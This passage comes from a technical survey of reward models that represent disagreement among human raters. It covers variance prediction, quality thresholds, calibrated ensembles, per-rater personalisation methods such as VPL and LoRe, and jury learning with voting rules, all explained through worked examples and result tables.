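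Even the best model's AUROC of 0.648 is modest. Suppose a quarter of all pairs are contested, and a developer uses that model to flag the quarter with the highest disagreement scores. If the scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a little under 40% of the flagged pairs will be contested, compared with 25% if the developer picked pairs at random. More than 60% of the contested pairs will go unflagged. With about 500 test pairs per dataset, the AUROC figures also have a margin of error of roughly ±0.05.

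*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a similar limit, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance in three datasets. The models put items in roughly the right order, but their predictions clustered in the middle of the range, and they rarely predicted zero variance even when raters agreed almost perfectly. Models trained on the whole distribution of ratings captured some of the pattern without being trained on variance, whereas training directly on variance could make a model fit noise. The predictions may fall short partly because the variance of a few ratings is itself a rough estimate.

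*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a more flexible model, whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, the model predicted several peaks more often where raters disagreed more and where their ratings were more polarised. The peaks are a useful addition to the variance, which can be the same whether raters split into two opposing groups or hold a broad range of mild opinions.

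### Why votes don't fix the scale

The votes on one pair give a single number, the vote share, but the mean-and-variance form has two means and two standard deviations to fit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that adding the same constant to every mean leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, because the formula depends only on the difference in means relative to the standard deviations.

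For example, a 60% vote share requires a gap between the means of about 0.25 times the combined spread, √(σA² + σB²). A gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10 fit the votes equally well. Developers therefore can't conclude from a large standard deviation that people disagree strongly.

This problem doesn't affect r² or the order of answers by their low quantiles, because multiplying everything by ten leaves both unchanged. But raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could also differ between prompts without changing any predicted vote. The votes alone therefore provide no common unit for comparing the spread on a medical question with the spread on a poem. Any common unit has to come from how the neural network happens to treat different prompts.

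The graded labels used by Zhang and colleagues solve part of the problem. Because the cut points stay at 0.5 and 1.5, multiplying every score by ten would turn most predicted ties and slight preferences into strong preferences, and the predictions would no longer fit the data. The labels fix the scale of the scores only to the extent that raters mean the same thing by "much better". They also don't fix the overall level, so the scores can't be used to tell whether both answers in a pair are good or both are bad.

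### Two quality thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes both the level and the scale by adding labels for individual answers. Each label records whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If raters' scores follow a normal distribution, the shares of raters who place an answer above each threshold are enough to calculate its mean and standard deviation:

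σ = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z for low − z for high)

μ = low threshold + σ × z for low

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose "acceptable" starts at 0 and "good" starts at 1. If 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, the standard deviation is 1 / (1 − 0) = 1 and the mean is 1. If only 69% find another answer acceptable (a z of 0.5) and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, because many combinations of mean and standard deviation put the same share of raters above it.

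The researchers tested the method in a simulation, drawing the threshold labels from known true values. The model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, which models trained on votes alone did not.

Real preference datasets seldom contain such labels, so the researchers used models to generate them. In one version, an existing reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored every answer. In two others, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated each answer on six qualities, and the researchers combined the ratings using fixed weights, such as 25% for factual correctness and 10% for conciseness. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of answers fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one.

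Replacing human judgments with a machine judge's scores loses information that the calculation needs: the shares that show how much people differ about whether an answer is good. The judge gives each answer one score, so its labels show only where that judge would place the answer, not how people would divide. The labels also bring in another evaluator. Raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed about length more than anything else, but the formula gives conciseness the same small weight for everyone.

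The accuracy results support the same conclusion. The table shows how often reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model picked the designated winner in RewardBench and the response people chose in PPE Preference.

| Method | MultiPref training: RewardBench | MultiPref training: PPE Preference | HelpSteer2 training: RewardBench | HelpSteer2 training: PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
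| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no thresholds | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

Adding thresholds raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.4 to 4.8 points for models trained on MultiPref, but changed it little for models trained on HelpSteer2. On real human choices, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The effects on the two measures differed more for the smallest model, which has a billion parameters. When it was trained on MultiPref, thresholds from Skywork raised its RewardBench accuracy from 48.1% to 67.0%, while its accuracy on human choices stayed at 56.8%.

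A likely explanation is that the machine labels taught the models what a correct answer looks like. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and none of the competing methods used its labels. Copying can't fully explain the results, because the model with thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both benchmarks (83.1% against 81.7%, and 61.0% against 57.6%). Training a single-score model on the same machine labels would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of predicting a spread. Both benchmarks test only whether a model picks the winner, so they don't measure whether the predicted spread matches real disagreement.

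Asking people would test the idea better. When Chua and colleagues asked Malaysian raters whether each answer was acceptable, they in effect collected labels for one threshold. A second question, such as whether the answer is good, would supply labels for the other.

### Several reward models in place of one

Another way to represent disagreement is to train several reward models, each representing one consistent set of preferences. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each model a weight, which counts toward the answer that model scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of the weight behind each answer matches the share of raters who preferred it.

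In the previous section's example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A single Bradley-Terry score for each answer got the vote shares for all three pairs wrong, but combining two reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 predicts them correctly.

An ensemble doesn't need as many members as there are raters. If a developer could copy k randomly chosen raters, the average squared error in the vote share would be at most 1 / (4k). With 25 copies, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

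The algorithm therefore builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model trains on the vote shares. The next trains on the remaining errors, so it concentrates on the pairs the ensemble predicts worst. The algorithm then recalculates all the weights and repeats the process.

The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose ten "raters" are reward models. They compared ensembles of these models with the best possible single model that picks one answer per pair, which is one that always picks the majority's answer. Two to four reward models were enough to predict vote shares on new prompts better than that single model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

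That bound is easy to beat on data with a lot of disagreement. If m is the share of raters in the majority, always picking the majority's answer has a squared error of (1 − m)², while predicting an even split has an error of (m − 0.5)². The second error minus the first is m − 0.75, so predicting an even split for every pair has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. It was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. Two reward models that always disagreed would therefore have beaten the bound on both datasets without learning anything. The result for the Reddit summaries is stronger evidence, because the average majority there was 84%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would have been a harder baseline to beat, since it can predict a 60% vote directly.

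The members of an ensemble also may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of raters prefer short answers and half prefer a formal tone. Vote shares can't show whether the same people hold both preferences. One calibrated ensemble could contain a reward model that favors short, formal answers and another that favors long, casual ones, while a second ensemble could pair short with casual and long with formal. Either ensemble would predict the votes perfectly, even if most raters matched neither of its reward models.

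Vote shares on pairs also may not show how many raters put each answer first. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair again splits evenly, but a third of raters put B first. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking for rankings or for the best of several answers when first choices matter.

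Some reward models in the ensemble may produce judgments that most raters would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most often with a limited loss of calibration. However, a model that reflects a small minority with firm opinions will also disagree with most raters, so this rule can remove the minority views that the ensemble was supposed to preserve.

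### Uses of the predicted spread

The simplest use is to flag items for people to examine. A developer can collect more ratings on pairs with a large predicted spread, or leave those pairs out of training. Either option costs less than hiring several raters for every pair. Zhang and colleagues used their HelpSteer2 model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts with the highest disagreement scores. For 21 of these, some answers complied and others refused, and another eight prompts were ambiguous. They didn't read a sample of the other prompts, so it is unclear how much better the model did than random selection would have.

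The flagged prompts exposed a fault in the benchmark. In every dispute over refusal, its judge preferred the answer that complied. On six of the ambiguous prompts, a model asked for clarification, and the judge marked that answer as the loser five times. One alternative is a judge that estimates how people's judgments would split instead of naming a winner, which is the aim of *Judging with Confidence* (2025).

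A large spread can also be a reason to ask the user what they want. If some raters wanted a simulated database and others wanted a description of one, a short question would show which the user prefers. With an ensemble, a developer could then use the language model whose reward model best matches that preference. But a clarifying question won't resolve a dispute over risk or correct careless ratings, which can also cause a large spread.

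**Caution** means choosing answers by a low quantile of their predicted scores, as in the jailbreak test. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports that this also helped when its reward models picked the best of several answers to 500 ordinary prompts. That test measured quality with another reward model that gives each answer a single score, so it can't show whether the chosen answers better served people who disagree with one another.

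In the grant example, a cautious rule applied to the true values would include the grant information, because the worst outcome for any student is then 0.4 instead of 0.1. The same rule would choose a poem that everybody finds tolerable over one that 60% of readers love and 40% dislike. With a quantile of 0.01, raters who hate an answer can determine its score even if they make up only 2% of all raters. That is reasonable when they object that the answer could injure someone, but much less so when they object to its headings.

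Finally, a developer can vary the answers to reflect the range of opinion. An ensemble makes this simple, because the developer can train one language model for each reward model and pick one at random to answer, using the ensemble's weights as probabilities. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing a user all the resulting answers, or merging them into one. They recommend random choice for creative work, and think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. Varying the answer at random would be wrong for a question with one correct answer.

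Training a language model directly on the distribution of human answers can have side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match the share of Americans who chose each option in a survey of political opinions. On new questions from the same survey, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

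All these uses depend on what caused the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues count careless and irrational choices as hidden context, along with differences between people, so a misclick and a firm conviction can both widen the distribution. The reward model's uncertainty can also widen it, because labels the model can't predict look like labels that people disagree about. *Diffusion Reward Models* uses the predicted spread to decide when to withhold a judgment on questions with correct answers, where the spread reflects the model's uncertainty rather than a difference of opinion.

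A developer also can't tell from a variance who disagrees or whether the same people dissent each time. That requires knowing who gave each rating.

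## Predicting the judgment of each rater

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can train an annotator-conditioned model, which uses information about a rater to predict that rater's judgment. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the benefit with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while varying the answer in proportion to these preferences disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that could tell the two groups apart could give each group the answer it prefers.

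On this pair, it would also raise the accuracy ceiling above 51%, to a level that depends only on how consistent each rater is.

### One output per rater

The most direct method needs a lot of labels from each person. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, took a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers and added a small output layer, or head, for every annotator. All the labels train the shared part of the model, but each head is trained only on its own annotator's labels. If the developer needs a single verdict, they can take a vote among the heads' predictions, so nobody has to combine the labels before training.

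They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had marked as hateful or not, labelling about 4,800 posts each on average. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms. The model with 18 heads scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5 and took seven times as long to train as the model with heads.

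The method has trouble when annotators contribute few labels. Another dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, had 82 annotators, six of whom supplied fewer than 100 training labels. Annotators marked fear in 1.6% of posts on average, so 100 labels would include one or two examples of it. Davani and colleagues found that the heads beat majority labels on two of six emotions, or on four of six when the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model also has no head for anyone outside the training data.

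Annotators who have labeled few examples can share an output head with others who tend to agree with them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators by agreement and models each cluster. The paper reports better results with this method than with either majority labels or one model per annotator.

### Describing the rater in words

A developer with only a few labels per person can describe the raters to the model instead. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had about 20 labels from each rater and predicted how offensive a rater would find a text on a scale from 0 to 4. Before each text, they inserted sentences about the rater's age, race, politics and other traits, and about the rater's answers to a survey on online content.

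| Information about the annotator | Average error in predicting one rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID number | 0.92 |
| Demographic traits | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

Demographic traits removed only about a tenth of the error, which fits the small group differences in other studies. A model that receives only traits must give the same prediction for everyone who shares them, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion. The annotator's race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem together worked as well as the full set of traits. A developer may therefore be able to skip more intrusive questions, such as those about sexual orientation.

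ID numbers probably failed because a language model can do little with an arbitrary number in its input. On the same data, the earlier jury learning system reduced its error from 0.81 to 0.61 by using IDs.

It is less clear how well the descriptions would work for annotators who are not in the training data. More than 91% of the full descriptions, which combined traits and survey answers, matched only one annotator. The researchers also split their data by text rather than by annotator, so an annotator with 20 labels would typically have about 18 in the training set. The model may therefore partly have learned to recognise individuals from their descriptions.

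### Inferring a hidden variable from past choices

Past choices can reveal tastes that no survey asks about. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a short list of numbers called z stands for whatever hidden context makes a rater choose as they do. The method works as follows:

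1. A neural network called an encoder reads several of the rater's past choices and outputs a range of plausible values for z.
2. The reward model takes a value of z from that range along with an answer, and gives the answer a score.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two such scores into a predicted choice.

Training improves the predictions and penalises the encoder if its values for z are too far from a fixed starting distribution. For a new rater, the developer only has to run the encoder on a few of that person's choices. A wide range for z means the rater's taste is still uncertain, so the developer can pick the questions that should narrow that range most. In simulated robot tasks, questions chosen this way worked as well as twice as many random ones.

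The hidden variable can also stop carrying useful information, a failure called posterior collapse. The reward model then treats every rater alike, despite being trained to distinguish them. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) report in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that this happened to VPL in their longer and more complex control tasks.

### Mixing shared reward functions

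Another family of methods assumes that people care about a few common qualities in different proportions. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents answers as points in a space and gives each rater an ideal point, so that the rater tends to prefer the answer closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all raters share.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the same idea directly to reward functions. The model has K shared functions, R₁ to R_K, each of which gives every answer a score. Rater i has K weights, and the rater's own score for an answer is

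score for rater i = wᵢ₁ × R₁(answer) + … + wᵢ_K × R_K(answer)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each recorded choice, let g be the rater's score for the chosen answer minus the rater's score for the rejected one. If rater i made nᵢ choices, the joint loss is

loss = sum over raters of (1 / nᵢ) × sum over that rater's choices of log(1 + e^(−g))

The last term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss written another way, and dividing by nᵢ keeps raters who made many judgments from dominating. Training adjusts the shared functions and every rater's weights together. With K = 1, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to an ordinary reward model. If K is too large, the model can fit each rater separately and learn little that carries over to new people. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues kept an existing reward model frozen and trained only a new final layer with K outputs.

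Nobody specifies what the functions should measure, but suppose that one happens to reward thoroughness and the other brevity. In the necklace example, the long answer might score 2 points higher than the short one on thoroughness and 2 points lower on brevity.

| Rater | Weight on thoroughness | Weight on brevity | Score gap in favour of the long answer | Chance of choosing the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
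| First rater | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Second rater | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 | 31% |

The same two functions therefore give opposite predictions for the two raters. A pooled model could only learn their average, a 54% chance that a rater picks the long answer.

The developer fits the model to a new rater by keeping the functions fixed and finding the weights that best explain the rater's choices. Suppose a new rater judges three pairs of answers. The table shows how much higher or lower the chosen answer scored than the rejected one in each pair.

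| Choice | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −2 | +2 |
| Short answer | −1 | +3 |
| Long answer | +3 | −1 |

If the weight on thoroughness is w, the three score gaps are 2 − 4w, 3 − 4w and 4w − 1. The product of the three Bradley-Terry probabilities measures how well each value of w fits the choices.

| Weight on thoroughness | Probability of all three choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
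| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 3% |

A weight of about 0.3 fits the new rater's three choices best, so the new rater resembles the second rater. The choices make a strong taste for thoroughness unlikely, but a weight of 0.5 fits them almost as well as 0.3.

Because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, it can't represent a person who dislikes something that a function rewards, unless another function rewards the opposite. Barreto and colleagues use a similar model without this restriction. In their version, finding a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression, so an algorithm can reliably find the weights with the lowest loss.

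They also studied whether a developer should collect more ratings per person or recruit more people. They proved a limit on how far a model's loss on the training data can differ from its loss across the whole population. With m raters and n ratings from each, the main term is proportional to

√((variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m)

Variation here means how much the model's loss varies. If the two kinds of variation are equal and there are 10,000 ratings in total, the limit is about a third as large with 1,000 raters giving 10 ratings each as with 100 raters giving 100 each. More ratings from the same people can't make up for having too few people. For a fixed total, the limit is smallest with one rating per person, but a developer needs several ratings from someone to estimate that person's weights.

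### Tests on simulated users

Simulated users are convenient because researchers know exactly what each one prefers, but they can make a method look better than it is. Poddar and colleagues created two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, and kept only pairs on which they disagreed. VPL predicted their choices with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for Bradley-Terry. Because the users disagreed on every pair, a model that gives each answer a single score could reach at most about 50%.

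Bose and colleagues simulated users of PersonalLLM by mixing the scores of ten reward models in random proportions. After nine choices from each of 1,000 new users, LoRe predicted their other choices with 93.3% accuracy when tastes were most varied, compared with 86.4% for Bradley-Terry. When tastes were most alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. The test suited LoRe unusually well because these users were weighted mixtures of a few reward functions, as LoRe assumes. The choices were also easy to predict because each pair consisted of a user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

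Barreto and colleagues gave each simulated user a like or dislike for each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, their model correctly predicted about 70% of those users' further choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt.

In the most useful comparison, the researchers retrained the final layer of an ordinary reward model for each new user, and it did no better than the same model without personalisation. A model trained on pooled votes may not have learned the features on which people differ, and retraining its final layer on a few choices from a new user can't add them.

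Personalisation helps less when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a model with separate weights for each person may then need more data than a shared model to reach the same accuracy.

### Tests on real raters

Tests on data from real people have shown smaller gains and some conflicting results. Bose and colleagues trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 20 workers and tested on comparisons by 20 others. They also used PRISM, whose participants come from 75 countries, training on 643 people and testing on another 643. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, later tested some of the same methods on PRISM with new people and new conversations.

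| Test on new raters | Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 100 choices per training rater | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 choices per training rater | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (8-billion-parameter model) | 57.1% | 58.2% | – | 51.7% |

On the Reddit data, each new rater supplied 50 choices. LoRe's lead over Bradley-Terry shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training rater supplied 150 choices instead of 100. The workers had labelled an average of about 4,000 pairs each, so a pooled model trained on all the available data might have narrowed the gap further.

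LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is surprising because each new rater supplied only about four choices, which leaves their weights very uncertain. PRISM's participants may differ more from one another than the Reddit workers, since many of their conversations were about values and controversial subjects. But in the later test, LoRe was about five points worse than Bradley-Terry on the same dataset. Bose and colleagues started from a trained reward model, while Zhang, Yuan and colleagues started from Llama models. That may explain why Bradley-Terry scored lower in the later test, but not why the two methods swapped order. Until someone tests both setups on the same people and conversations, the ten-point gain is weak evidence for personalisation.

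EpiPersona assigns a rater's past choices to learned persona codes that all raters share, then combines those codes with the current conversation. On PRISM, it predicted choices with 58.5% accuracy using the 8-billion-parameter model and 60.2% using a 3-billion-parameter one, one to four points above Bradley-Terry. Its lead was larger on Chatbot Arena, but the margins of error there were more than five points either way.

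Another version of EpiPersona writes a description of what the rater is likely to want and gives it to a language model acting as a judge. On Chatbot Arena, the judge picked the rater's preferred answer 64.4% of the time with no information about the rater and 66.1% with the description, a difference well within the margin of error. This version and two other methods that describe raters in words did worse when a conversation was unlike the rater's earlier ones. For example, someone who wants brief shopping advice may want a long answer about a medical diagnosis.

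The way a dataset is collected can also hide differences between people. Chen and colleagues found that strict rating instructions had removed much of the variety from existing preference data, so a personalised model has little to learn from it.

### Learning from anonymous votes

Many datasets don't record who gave each rating, but contradictory choices can still show what people disagree about. Kalra and colleagues represent each option as a list of numbers and subtract the numbers for the rejected option from those for the chosen one. They apply principal component analysis to these differences to find the directions in which they vary most.

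For example, suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 100 words. If every rater chooses the longer answer, the difference in length is always +100, so it doesn't vary. If half the raters choose the shorter answer, half the differences are −100, and length stands out as a direction of disagreement. The method keeps both ends of each direction, since some people want more of a quality and others less. A new user then answers a few questions, and the directions that best predict those answers get the most weight. Kalra and colleagues report that the method predicted users' preferences better than VPL, but they tested it on simulated control tasks such as driving, not on language.

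Careless votes create the same pattern, so length would also look like a matter of taste if everyone tossed a coin.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with several scoring components, called experts, on ordinary preference pairs. A router weights each expert according to the prompt. With the usual training objective, the experts behaved almost identically and the router used them almost equally. The researchers then added penalties that pushed the router to use few experts at a time but all of them across the dataset, and that kept the experts' scores distinct.

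The experts then specialised in subjects such as cooking or fiction, although training used no subject labels. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. But when the researchers adjusted the router to new preferences using 50 examples from RPR, a personalisation benchmark, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same design without the penalties.

The specialisation was by subject, not by kind of person. As with the ensembles trained on vote shares, a developer can't tell from anonymous votes which tastes go together in the same person. That requires several choices from each person, either in the training data or when a new user starts using the system.

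### When a prediction mistakes noise for taste

The fewer choices a developer has from a rater, the more each mistake matters. If the rater in the example with three choices meant to choose the short answer every time but clicked the wrong button on the last pair, the best weight on thoroughness should have been 0 instead of 0.3. If 20% of choices are flipped, as the memory study's retest would imply, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four choices is wrong.

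An inattentive rater can also look like a moderate one. On the necklace pair, a rater who tosses a coin and one who values thoroughness and brevity equally both have a 50% chance of choosing the long answer. LoRe could give both weights near 0.5. A retest would distinguish them only if it included pairs on which a balanced rater would have a clear favourite.

A model can also fit the raters in its training data without learning much that applies to others. In the PRISM test by Bose and colleagues, PAL predicted new choices by those raters with 70.8% accuracy, nearly matching LoRe, but its accuracy for new raters was only 59.0%. Developers should therefore report the two results separately. They can also base initial predictions for a new user on the average of the training raters, as Chen and colleagues suggest, and move away from that average only as they gather evidence about the user.

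### Privacy and conflicting predictions

Removing names doesn't make the data anonymous. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, most combinations of traits and survey answers matched only one person. Using only past choices avoids the need to ask raters about their traits, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues warn that what a model learns from those choices may still reveal political beliefs or health conditions. Companies could use the same information to monitor people or tailor persuasive messages to their weaknesses. Keeping each user's weights on their own device is one precaution. The reward-mixture method makes this fairly practical, because the shared functions can stay on a central server and each new user adds only a few numbers.

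Accurate predictions also don't settle what to do when raters want different things. If the two raters in the necklace example use separate chatbots, each can get the answer they probably prefer. If both must get the same answer, averaging their predicted probabilities slightly favours the long answer, while giving each rater one vote produces a tie.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes this choice explicit. Its system uses a reward mixture to predict how each rater would rank several candidate answers, then applies a voting rule to the rankings. Freedman tested it on simulated people with moral outlooks meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The winning answer could change with the voting rule or the mix of people on the panel, even though the predictions for each person stayed the same.

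## Choosing whose judgments decide: juries and group weights

Even when a developer can predict how each rater would judge an answer, someone has to decide how much each prediction counts. Training on pooled ratings settles this by default, giving the most influence to whoever supplies the most ratings. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers state the weights openly. Their system predicts how individual raters would vote, then decides using the predicted votes of a panel whose makeup the developer specifies. They built it to judge whether online comments were toxic, not to choose between chatbot answers.

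### How a predicted jury reaches a verdict

The system learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also reported their race, gender, politics and other traits. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network predicts the score that each rater would give a new comment. Its inputs are three lists of numbers, called embeddings, which represent the text, the rater's groups and the individual rater. The group embeddings use data from everyone in a group, and the individual embedding captures how one person differs from the rest.
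2. The developer fills the jury's seats, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each one. A description can be broad (a woman) or narrow (a Black woman with liberal politics).
3. The system draws 100 juries at random that fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
4. The median of those 100 averages is the verdict. In the tests, a score of 1 or more counted as toxic.

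Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most of them. The system also shows how many of the sampled juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

Suppose that older raters find a particular comment more offensive than younger ones do. The scores in this example are invented.

| Age group | Average predicted score | Seats on the first jury | Seats on the second jury |
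|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 35–54 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 55 and over | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Jury average | | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Verdict | | Not toxic | Toxic |

Giving two more seats to the oldest group reverses the verdict, although no rater's predicted score has changed. The second verdict is very close. If scores within each age group have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 28% of juries with the first make-up would call the comment toxic, compared with 51% with the second.

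The system can also search for the smallest change in seats that would flip a verdict by moving the average across the threshold. It measures the size of a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares. The change in the table has a total of 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. Moving only one seat would not flip the verdict. Moving two seats from the youngest group to the oldest would, but that change has a total of 2² + 2² = 8.

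The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment. For example, a developer might keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women when a comment mentions #MeToo.

### How accurate the predicted jurors were

On comments outside the training data, the jury model's predictions differed from a rater's actual score by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts one score per comment for everybody, was off by 0.90 points. A version of the jury model that was given raters' group traits but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group traits therefore account for about a third of the improvement, and raters' identities account for the rest.

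The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 35% higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. The text component was a small language model trained on tweets, so the absolute figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning how harshly each person rates. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which a classifier became far more accurate when researchers raised or lowered its scores by a fixed amount for each rater. Harshness matters when a verdict depends on a threshold, but it doesn't affect which of two answers a rater prefers, so information about individual raters might help less with preference pairs.

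The researchers also checked predictions for whole juries, using 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment. The average error was 0.27 for the jury model and 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the jury model's errors for the ten jurors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the single-juror error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The jurors' errors were probably shared to some extent, so sampling more juries wouldn't remove that shared part.

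### The juries that moderators chose

Eighteen moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, each designed a twelve-seat jury for an imaginary platform. They chose jurors by race, gender and politics after reading sample comments. Gordon and colleagues analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

The researchers also calculated the average make-up of the raters behind each comment in the dataset, which they call the implicit jury. It was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the implicit jury. About three-quarters of the moderators' jurors were therefore non-White. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

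On average, these juries disagreed with the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The moderators' choice of seats may not explain all of these changes, because the comparison also replaced the standard classifier with the jury model. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the new jury had matched the dataset's make-up. Running the jury model with a matching jury would have separated the two effects.

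### Juries for reward models

Freedman's 2026 proposal, adaptive pluralistic alignment, applies juries to chatbot answers. Its jurors are reward mixtures that vote by ranking the candidate answers, whereas the toxicity system averages jurors' scores.

Voting and averaging can lead to different decisions. Suppose ten higher-income and two lower-income students from the grant example sit on a jury. Including the grant information raises an answer's value from 0.1 to 1.0 for lower-income students and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 for higher-income students. The jury would vote 10–2 against including it, but the answer's average value is higher with the information (0.50) than without it (0.43).

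Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome under this method, but it can under the Borda count.

Freedman drew 200 juries of each kind, each made up of 30 simulated people. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four voting rules tested in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of three questions. On a question about gender equality, mixed juries usually chose the 16th-century jurors' favourite answer under instant-runoff voting and the 20th-century jurors' favourite under the Borda count. Each of those answers won in only about two thirds of the draws, so another random jury with the same make-up would often have chosen differently. This is a good reason to sample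 many juries, as Gordon and colleagues did.

Freedman set the jurors' moral outlooks by hand and supplied the reward functions, so the test shows how the system works, not what real people would choose.

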